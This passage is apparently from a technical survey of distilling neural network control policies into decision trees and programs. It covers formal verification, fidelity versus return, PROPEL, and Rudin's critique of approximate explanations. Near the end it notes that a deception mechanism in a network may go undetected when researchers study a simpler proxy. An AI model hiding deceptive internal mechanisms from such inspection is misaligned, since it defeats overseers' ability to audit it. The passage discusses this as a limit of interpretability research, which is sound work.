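Verifiers have improved a great deal since then, and an annual competition compares them on shared problems. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets, with 3,618 problems in total (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The largest network, an image classifier,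 has 138 million parameters. One set concerns approximations of neural controllers and uses networks with about 203,000 parameters and four inputs. If the TORCS teacher's three large layers follow one another, it has roughly 740,000 weights, fewer than several of the competition's networks.

A problem's difficulty depends on more than its size, and a verifier can run out of time on a problem of any size. In a typical problem, the verifier checks whether a classifier gives the same answer when one image changes slightly, so each input varies only within a narrow range. A fidelity check has to cover all the states a controller might meet. The verifier's first bounds are loose over such a wide region, so it has to split the region many more times.

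Decision trees suit these tools well because each leaf covers a box of inputs and has one fixed output. One query per leaf can check whether the network stays within $\delta$ of that output throughout the box, so the 769-node Pong tree would need 385 queries. Comparing a network with another network, or with a program compiled into one, requires a query that covers both networks. The competition's standard format could not express such a query until version 2.0, which came out in 2026 according to Ladner and colleagues.

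None of this helps when the program and the teacher have different inputs. The Pong teacher received images and the tree received seven numbers, so a solver would also need a description of every image the game can produce for those numbers.

A "no disagreement" answer is also only as reliable as the tool that gives it. SobolBox, one of the 2026 entrants, bases these answers on sampled outputs, and its developer describes them as high-confidence but unsound. Many verifiers model the network in exact real arithmetic, but computers round numbers when they run it, so a disagreement very close to $\delta$ may appear on one machine and not on another. The organisers stopped accepting counterexamples with inputs slightly outside the permitted region for 2026, because the old rule could count two contradictory answers as correct.

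### When a proof about the program covers the network

Suppose someone has proved that the program never drives off the track. Four premises are enough to extend the conclusion to the network:

1. The program's and network's outputs differ by at most $\delta$ at every state in $R$.
2. The program is safe from every permitted starting state, even if each of its actions is off by any amount up to $\delta$.
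3. Under the same errors, the car never leaves $R$.
4. The proof's model of the environment includes everything the real environment can do.

The car starts inside $R$, so by the first premise the network's action differs from the program's by at most $\delta$. The second and third premises allow for an error of that size, so the next state is safe and still inside $R$, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. Without the third premise, the car could leave $R$ and reach a state where nothing bounds the difference between the two actions.

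A proof that the program is safe with no action errors is not enough. Suppose a car's distance from the centre line changes by half the steering action at each step, and the program steers with $-0.4x$. With an error $w$ the distance becomes

$$x_{t+1} = 0.8x_t + 0.5w$$

Without errors, the car returns to the centre from anywhere. With errors of up to 0.4, a car that starts on the track, between −1 and 1, stays on it, since $0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 1$. With errors of up to 0.5, a car at the edge can reach 1.05. A network is therefore safe if its outputs are always within 0.4 of the program's. A proven gap of 0.5 is not enough to show that the network is safe, although it may still be.

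If the car always starts within 0.5 of the centre line, the evaluator can use that smaller region for $R$. The verifier then has less to check, but the gap must be at most 0.2 to keep the car inside $R$.

Discrete actions can't differ by a small amount, so the evaluator has to prove either that the two policies choose the same action throughout $R$ or that the run stays safe whichever action is taken in the states where they might differ.

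Few studies have checked the first premise. Abdelzad and colleagues criticised VIPER, MoËT and related work for this in 2021. They wrote that, despite what some titles suggest, these studies proved properties of decision trees, not of the networks the trees came from, and didn't account for differences in behaviour between the two. An engineer who deploys the network can't rely on such a proof.

Deploying the tree in place of the network answers this criticism. Bastani and colleagues intended the tree to be used this way, since their stated aim was to learn policies that are easy to verify. Fidelity then matters only as a way of finding a good tree. The criticism still applies wherever the network remains in control.

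Abdelzad and colleagues' own measure, the non-divergent path length, can replace the first premise with a statistical one. If both policies are deterministic, the network's probability of failing within $T$ steps is at most the program's probability of failing plus the probability that the two choose different actions within those steps. The evaluator can estimate the probability of disagreement from runs, but the result depends on how the runs start and is no longer a proof about every input.

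### What VIPER proved

Bastani and colleagues proved that a tree never loses a simplified version of Pong, in which a wall replaces the opponent. The field is 30 units wide and 20 high, the paddle is 8 units long, and the ball's vertical speed is always between 1 and 2 units a step. The state is five continuous numbers, so trying every starting position is impossible.

They reduced the problem to a single claim, that a ball starting in the upper half of the field always returns there within 40 steps. If that is true once, it is true again from the new position, so the game never ends. They wrote the motion of the ball and the tree's decisions as linear constraints for each of the 40 steps, and asked the solver Z3 for a start from which the ball fails to return. (The printed formula joins the cases of the motion with "or" where it needs "and". As printed it would allow the ball to jump anywhere,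 and the proof could not have succeeded.)

The 31-node tree had played perfectly, as had its teacher, which scored the maximum in 50 test games. But the solver found a starting state near the side of the field from which the tree's paddle moves back and forth and can miss the ball. The tests did not rule out this failure, since 50 successful games are compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.8 per cent.

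The solver proved that either of two repairs removed every losing start. One added a node at the top of the tree that chose a safer action in the problem region, and the other lengthened the paddle to 9 units. Every check took less than about 5 seconds.

The original network didn't lose from the starting position where the tree lost, but Bastani and colleagues say they couldn't tell whether it loses from others. The repaired tree therefore has a guarantee that the network lacks.

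Their cart-pole proof was more limited. A controller had to move the cart to the right without letting the pole fall, and a tree with three nodes earned the maximum reward over 200 steps. Z3 took 1.5 seconds to prove that the pole stays close enough to upright, but only for the first ten of those steps and under a linear approximation of the physics. The proof covers every start with all four variables within 0.05 of zero, which testing a sample of starts could not do, but it doesn't bound the error in the approximation.

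They also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the system returns to its target after a small disturbance. Neither the network nor the tree distilled from it turned out to be stable, because a controller can earn full reward without the system ever settling. They therefore distilled another tree from a controller computed from the equations of motion. They proved that this tree is stable from every state within 0.03 of the target in each variable, again using an approximation of the physics. Because this tree was not distilled from a neural network, the proof cannot be transferred to one.

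### Sixteen properties of a drone controller

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* tries to apply verification results for decision trees to the neural networks they were distilled from. Its drones move on a 20 × 20 grid, exchange messages and try to reach three targets within 200 steps. The main experiments use five drones, and the 15-level trees matched the drones' networks on 97.9 per cent of held-out decisions.

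The study translated the trees into a probabilistic model and used the model checker PRISM to compute the probabilities of various events. The model met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five on safety. It failed the other two because the drones reached all the targets in only 43.8 per cent of runs, against a required 50, and did not divide up their roles often enough.

The model is not an exact copy of the trees, because at each leaf it sometimes replaces the tree's action with a random one, at a rate estimated from data. It also treats drones in pairs and represents the others by movement frequencies from 1,000 simulated runs. The study says that the results are not guaranteed to err on the safe side. Its worst-case figure for one source of error is 1.68 percentage points for seven drones. This is already above the 1 per cent limit on collisions, though the study describes the total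 as well below that limit.

A short proposition connects fidelity to safety by adding $T\varepsilon$, the earlier bound on the chance of any disagreement in a run, to the tree's own risk:

$$p_N \le p + T\varepsilon$$

where $p$ is the tree's chance of a bad event and $p_N$ is the network's. With $\varepsilon = 0.021$ and $T = 200$, the bound is about 4.2, and the study itself calls it vacuous.

The model's collision probability was 0.3 per cent, so staying within the 1 per cent limit over 200 steps requires $\varepsilon$ to be at most 0.000035, or one disagreement in about 29,000 decisions. The validation set had only 20,000 decisions, so even a perfect score on it would leave a 95 per cent upper bound of about 0.00015 on $\varepsilon$, which could add 3 percentage points to the collision probability over 200 steps. With five drones, the added term can be up to five times larger, because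 any of them can be the first to depart from its network.

The evidence that the networks are safe therefore comes from somewhere else. The study also ran the networks themselves for 10,000 episodes:

| Event | Tree model | Networks | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.3% | 0.2% | ±0.09 |
| Leaving the permitted area | 2.1% | 1.8% | ±0.26 |
| Keeping a minimum separation | 97.2% | 97.8% | ±0.29 |
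| Reaching at least one target | 97.8% | 98.4% | ±0.25 |
| Reaching all targets | 43.8% | 48.2% | ±0.98 |
| Coordinated capture | 82.4% | 86.1% | ±0.68 |

The paper describes the safety differences as within the confidence intervals, but all six are larger than the margin of error. They are still small, and the networks did better than the model every time. The simulations, which don't depend on the trees, put the networks' collision rate well below 1 per cent. Both the simulations and the model assume that the drones start at random positions, so neither result covers drones that start close together.

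In the study, only 7 per cent of disagreements between the trees and networks happened within two cells of another drone, while 68 per cent happened where at least three others were in communication range. The low share near other drones may explain why the collision figures were so close, although it would help to know what share of all decisions the drones made within that distance.

### Guarantees when the environment is unknown

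VIPER's proofs needed equations for the environment, which are often unavailable. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) learn a model of the environment instead. They run the trained network and use the recordings to sort continuous states into a finite set of abstract ones. At the same time, they learn how likely each abstract state is to follow another and distill the network into a policy that acts on abstract states. A model checker can then compute, for example, the distilled policy's chance of reaching a dangerous state in the finite model.

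They also prove how far that answer can be from the truth. For the discounted probability of an event, where later events count for less, the average error over the states that the distilled policy visits is at most

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\hat{L} + \text{sampling error}, \qquad \hat{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\big[1 - \bar{P}(\bar{s}_{t+1} \mid \bar{s}_t, \bar{a}_t)\big]$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $T$ is the number of recorded steps, and $\bar{P}$ is the probability the learned model assigned to the abstract state that came next. An evaluator can compute $\hat{L}$ just by running the distilled policy.

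With $\gamma = 0.99$ the multiplier is 99, so for the bound to guarantee an error below 0.1, $\hat{L}$ must be about 0.001 or less. By their formula, estimating $\hat{L}$ to within 0.001 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 2.2 million steps. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which usually assumes independent samples, but successive steps of a run are not independent. Randomness in the environment also counts against the model, since even a perfect model adds 0.5 to the sum at a step where two abstract states are equally likely to come next.

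The guarantee compares the distilled policy in the real environment with the same policy in the learned model. The original network supplies training data, but the guarantee doesn't limit how much the distilled policy's behavior can differ from the network's. So, like VIPER's proofs, it is useful to someone who deploys the distilled policy.

The bound is also an average, and is much weaker for individual states. Delgrange and colleagues separately bound how much the values of two states can differ if the model treats them as the same, and this bound is inversely proportional to how often each state occurs. For a state that occurs once in 10,000 steps, the average bound is multiplied by at least 10,000, which leaves practically no guarantee.

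## When a difference from the teacher is a fault

Suppose a program steers gently through a bend where its teacher, a neural network, swings the wheel from side to side, and both cars get through. Whether this difference is a fault depends on the program's purpose. If the network will keep driving the car and people use the program to explain it, every difference is an error, even one that improves the driving. If the program will replace the network, a difference matters only if it makes the driving worse.

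| What the program does | As an explanation of the network | As a replacement for it |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the other of two equally good actions | Wrong | Harmless |
| Finishes a lap on which the network crashes | Wrong, and hides a weakness | Better than the network |
| Crashes at the same bend as the network | Right | No better than the network |
| Crashes where the network finishes | Wrong | Worse than the network |

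### The fidelity-accuracy dilemma

Zhou identified this conflict in rules extracted from classifiers and called it the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. Suppose the network classifies 900 of 1,000 examples correctly. Rules that copy it perfectly have a fidelity of 100 per cent and an accuracy of 90 per cent. For rules that are always right, the two figures are reversed. In general,

$$\text{accuracy} + \text{fidelity} \le 1 + a_N$$

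where $a_N$ is the network's accuracy, because on each example that the network gets wrong, the rules can score on at most one of the two measures. Here the sum can't exceed 1.9. If the rules switch from the right answer to the network's answer on one example, fidelity rises by 0.001 and accuracy falls by 0.001. The average of the two scores stays the same, although the rules have become a better explanation and a worse classifier.

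Zhou proposes dropping one of the four criteria from Andrews and colleagues, depending on the purpose of the extraction. Zhou would drop fidelity in rule extraction *using* neural networks, where the network is only a means of finding good rules, and accuracy in rule extraction *for* neural networks, where the rules are a means of understanding the network.

### The dilemma for agents

*Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* (Bewley, 2020) applies this argument to policies. No action is simply correct for an agent, so expected return replaces accuracy. An evaluator can measure fidelity on the teacher's states, the program's states, or a selection of interesting states. Other possible measures of fidelity are the gap between the two policies' returns and the distance between their distributions of state–action pairs.

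Bewley points out that if this last distance were zero, the program would be identical to the teacher and would score perfectly on everything else. This is strictly true only in the states that the policies visit, since a branch that never runs doesn't affect the distribution. A short program will seldom reach zero, and reducing the distance doesn't necessarily improve fidelity or return.

Bewley criticises several studies for fitting a program by one measure and judging it by another. In one, researchers fitted a decision tree to match a network that played a Mario game, then measured the tree's reward. The reward levelled off about 30 per cent below the network's, and increasing the tree's depth from 6 to 7 did not improve it. In Bewley's own earlier driving experiments, the largest trees matched the teacher on more than 99.9 per cent of unseen test examples, but medium-sized trees were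 about twice as good at avoiding crashes. A medium-sized tree is therefore the better choice for driving the car, although the largest tree, if it is still readable, describes the teacher more faithfully.

Bewley objects that the VIPER paper uses its tree to prove properties of the network. This criticism seems misplaced, because the paper's stated aim is to deploy the tree.

Bewley also argues that nobody should judge an explanation by putting it in control of the agent. This is a little too strict, because if the program's expected return differs from the teacher's, the two policies must differ somewhere, and watching the program control the agent may show where.

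According to Bewley, there is no coherent halfway point between the two purposes. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli come close to looking for one in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025). They want the linear policy most similar to the teacher, not the best linear policy, but they especially want it to match the teacher's performance. In their example of a trading network, prices hardly move most of the time, so buying or not buying makes little difference. The simple policy should therefore copy the network above all at the few moments when most of the profit is at stake.

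Their method starts from a lower limit on the program's return, which in the earlier notation is

$$J - J_N \ge \mathbb{A} - \frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)^3}\,\lVert \pi - \pi_N \rVert^2$$

Here $\mathbb{A}$ is the advantage, $Q_N(s,a) - V_N(s)$, averaged over the teacher's states and the program's actions. This average is VIPER's loss with the sign reversed. The second term penalises differences between the two policies' action probabilities.

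Giving more weight to important decisions is compatible with explaining a network, but the first term works against fidelity when the advantage is positive. Suppose the network brakes in some state and earns 90 from there, whereas coasting would have earned 100. The advantage of coasting is +10, so the first term favours a program that coasts, which makes the program a worse description of the network where the network is making a mistake. Weighting each mismatch by the absolute value of the advantage would avoid this.

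### How the TORCS search used the teacher

The formal goal of Verma and colleagues is to find the program with the highest expected return among those the sketch allows, regardless of how closely it matches the teacher. They searched by distance from the teacher because small changes to a program can change its return irregularly, which makes return hard to search on directly. The algorithm still uses reward to choose its starting point, by running several programs that behave much like the teacher and picking the one with the highest reward. It also uses reward to decide when to stop. If the next program, chosen by distance, gets no more reward than the current one, the algorithm keeps the current one and stops.

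The algorithm can therefore reject a program for getting less reward, even if it is closer to the teacher. This is right when the program is meant to replace the teacher, but wrong when it is meant to explain the teacher's behavior.

The programs it chose drove quite differently from their teachers:

| | Teacher, CG-Speedway-1 | Program, CG-Speedway-1 | Teacher, Aalborg | Program, Aalborg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
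| Lap time | 54.27 s | 61.56 s | 109.66 s | 158.87 s |
| Average reward | 118.39 | 115.32 | 71.23 | 54.91 |
| Standard deviation of steering | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.25 |

Verma and colleagues present the smoother steering as an advantage, and for a real car it probably would be. But their reward has no term for smoothness, and the program gets slightly less reward than the network on the easier track and 23 per cent less on the harder one. Someone who wants smooth steering from a replacement should include it in the reward or set it as a separate requirement. The programs also completed new tracks on which the networks crashed, which counts in their favour as replacements.

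The programs are misleading as explanations of the teacher. TORCS accepts steering values from −1 to 1. If the teacher's outputs stay in that range, a standard deviation of 0.90 means that at least about three-quarters of its commands on Aalborg turned the wheel more than halfway to its limit. (The average squared output must be at least 0.81, and commands smaller than 0.5 in size contribute less than 0.25 each.) The program's steering formula gently returns the car to the centre line, without these swings. It may describe the teacher's average steering over a second or so, but Verma and colleagues didn't test this.

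### PROPEL and the moving teacher

If the program only has to perform well, the teacher can change between distillations. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) introduced PROPEL, which works this way. It starts with a program, either written by hand or distilled from a network, then alternates between changing the teacher and distilling it into a new program.

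The first step leaves the program $e$ fixed and trains a neural network $f$ to improve on it. The combined policy is

$$h(s) = e(s) + \lambda f(s)$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant that limits the correction. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts $f$ so that the combined policy earns more. The second step distills $h$ into a new program by dataset aggregation. The next round trains a correction to that program, so the teacher is different each time.

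A small example shows why this can find a better program. Suppose a driving policy has two settings: $a$ is how strongly it reacts to the car's distance from the centre line, and $b$ is how strongly it reacts to the road ahead. Its cost is

$$(a-1)^2 + (b-1)^2 + (a-1)(b-1)$$

The best network has $a = b = 1$ and a loss of 0. The program has no input for the road ahead, so its $b$ is always 0. The program that copies the network most closely has $a = 1$ and a loss of 1, but the best program has $a = 1.5$ and a loss of 0.75, because a stronger reaction to distance partly makes up for the missing input.

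One small training step (a tenth of the gradient) from the closest copy takes the combined policy to $a = 1.1$ and $b = 0.2$. Distillation sets $b$ back to 0 but keeps $a = 1.1$. The next round raises $a$ to 1.18, and further rounds bring it closer to 1.5. The final program is further from the original network than the first copy was, and drives better.

Verma, Le and colleagues tested PROPEL on five TORCS tracks with 25 random seeds each. They compared it with the earlier search, which distills a fixed network once. Four of the tracks gave these median lap times, with the share of seeds that crashed in brackets:

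| Track | Network | Program from a fixed network | Program from PROPEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 79 s (24%) | 108 s (24%) | 94 s (4%) |
| Aalborg | 101 s (40%) | 163 s (40%) | 147 s (12%) |
| Ruudskogen | No median (68%) | No median (68%) | 125 s (16%) |
| Alpine 2 | No median (92%) | No median (92%) | 257 s (16%) |

PROPEL's programs are faster than those distilled from a fixed network and crash much less, but the moving teacher is probably not the only reason. The fixed-network programs have the same crash rates as their networks, which suggests that each program failed whenever its teacher did. PROPEL started from a simple hand-written controller that was slow, at 313 seconds on G-Track, but never crashed. When Verma, Le and colleagues started PROPEL from trained networks instead, it also failed on several tracks. Much of its success on the hardest tracks may therefore come from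 the safer start.

Fidelity is hard to interpret for a program made this way, so return is the useful measure. When the search starts from a hand-written controller, there is no original network to compare with. The latest teacher is available, but it is the previous program plus a small correction, so even the previous program would score well against it.

### Readability and performance in 40,000 small policies

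Kohler and colleagues studied how much performance a readable replacement usually gives up, comparing linear formulas, ordinary decision trees, "oblique" trees (which test weighted sums of variables) and small neural networks. They rewrote every policy as plain Python with each operation written out, then measured its computing time and size. They used computing time to estimate the effort of working through one decision by hand, and size to estimate the effort of reading the whole policy.

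The two measures can disagree. Trees were more readable than small networks when measured by computing time, but a small network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by code size. Both measures are indirect. Kohler and colleagues didn't test human readers, but they found that their results broadly agreed with earlier user studies.

Simpler policies sometimes earned as much reward as complex ones, or more. On LunarLander, simplifying the policy up to a point did not reduce reward, and the best compromise between simplicity and reward was a small network. On Pong, the best compromise was a tree, and only policies above a certain level of readability solved the game. Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity can help a policy generalise. Alternatively, the standard algorithm for fitting trees may have worked better on Pong than the one for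 small networks.

No type of policy was best across all tasks. The small policies almost always matched their teachers on simple control tasks, but on average fell short on simulated robots and Atari games. None solved Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 state variables, even though solving it required no more than the teacher's score. The Atari results are less certain because they come from only about 400 of the roughly 40,000 policies.

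These comparisons measure return rather than agreement with the teacher, so they are evidence about how well a program can replace the network. The choice of measure can also affect which distillation method looks better. Kohler and colleagues found that dataset aggregation produced better-performing policies than behavioural cloning on simple control tasks and simulated robots. On CartPole, Abdelzad and colleagues found that trees trained by behavioural cloning had far fewer mismatches with the teacher than those trained with dataset aggregation.

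### Rudin's objection to approximate explanations

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues against using a second model to explain a network when the decisions seriously affect people's lives. Rudin argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the network completely could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the network 90 per cent of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and a user who can't tell which cases those are can't trust it in any case. Engineers also have two models to troubleshoot instead of one when something goes wrong.

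Anyone who has both the network and the program distilled from it can run them on the same state and check whether they choose the same action. If they don't, the program can't explain the network's decision in that state. This check doesn't cover untested states, and even when the actions match, it doesn't show that the program gives the right reason for the choice.

An approximation can still be informative if its users know where it holds. Suppose a program matches the network on 98 per cent of decisions overall, but on 99.9 per cent on straights and 92 per cent in bends. The program is a good guide to how the network drives on straights, but readers should be much more careful about using it for bends. The evaluator should use one set of laps to choose a region where agreement is high and another to measure agreement there, because the laps used to choose the region will overstate it.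 Bewley likewise asks researchers to make the uncertainties of an approximation explicit. Rudin accepts that such models can be useful, but would call them summaries of predictions, not explanations.

Rudin prefers to use a readable model from the start. *Interpretable Machine Learning (2021)* repeats the proposal that people should use a black box for a high-stakes decision only after proving that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. If the same rule applied to policies, distilling a network into a readable program with the same return would show that the network was unnecessary.

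The case for replacing the network would then be strong on CG-Speedway-1, where the program earned almost as much reward as the network, and weaker on Aalborg. On a game like Seaquest, where none of the small policies played well enough, a small policy may serve only as an approximate explanation of the network. The explanation is also likely to be poor, because a program that can't play the game must differ from the network on some decisions that matter.

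### The same actions from a different computation

Rudin also points out that a model can reproduce a system's outputs while using different inputs. COMPAS is a proprietary system that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that the model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can roughly reproduce the scores of a system that uses only age and criminal history. Because COMPAS is secret, Rudin can't show that it ignores race, only that ProPublica's model doesn't prove that it uses race.

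The same problem arises in research on the internal workings of neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls it the proxy fidelity problem. Researchers often study a simpler model, the proxy, that reproduces a network's internal signals. Two networks can produce the same output by different internal algorithms, so the proxy may omit some of the original's mechanisms or add new ones. For example, if researchers find no mechanism for deception in the proxy, the original may still have one.

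The gap is wider for a distilled program, because the search compares only the program's outputs with the network's, not the signals inside the network. A perfect score on recorded states doesn't show which inputs the network uses, as in the COMPAS case. Proof that the two agree on every possible input would settle that, and the program would then predict every action correctly, but the proof wouldn't show how the network computes those actions.

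For instance, a program might steer with $0.7x$, while one group of units in the network computes $0.9x$ and another subtracts $0.2x$. The program and the network give identical outputs for every $x$. If an engineer removes the second group to make the network smaller, its steering becomes $0.9x$, and the engineer could not have predicted this from the program.

Barez and colleagues suggest interchange interventions as a way to test whether a proxy and a network share a mechanism. Suppose a program first estimates where the car is heading, $p$, then chooses a steering strength $g$ that depends on speed, and outputs $-gp$. An experimenter suspects that a certain group of units in the network represents $p$, and picks two situations:

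| | $p$ | $g$ | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| First situation | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.20 |
| Second situation | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| First situation, with $p$ from the second | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

The experimenter runs the network on the first situation but replaces the activity of those units with their activity from the second. If they represent $p$ as the program does, the network's steering should change from about −0.20 to about 0.30. If it stays at −0.20, either the experimenter chose the wrong units or the network doesn't compute its steering this way. A convincing test repeats the swap for many pairs of situations. The test also requires access to the network's internal activity, which ordinary distillation doesn't require.

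Even careful tests of this kind may not identify a single correct explanation. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks trained on group operations, such as combining two rearrangements of a list. In 2023, researchers proposed an account of the algorithm that the networks had learned. A second team argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, a third team showed that both accounts were incomplete and proposed a broader one that covered them.
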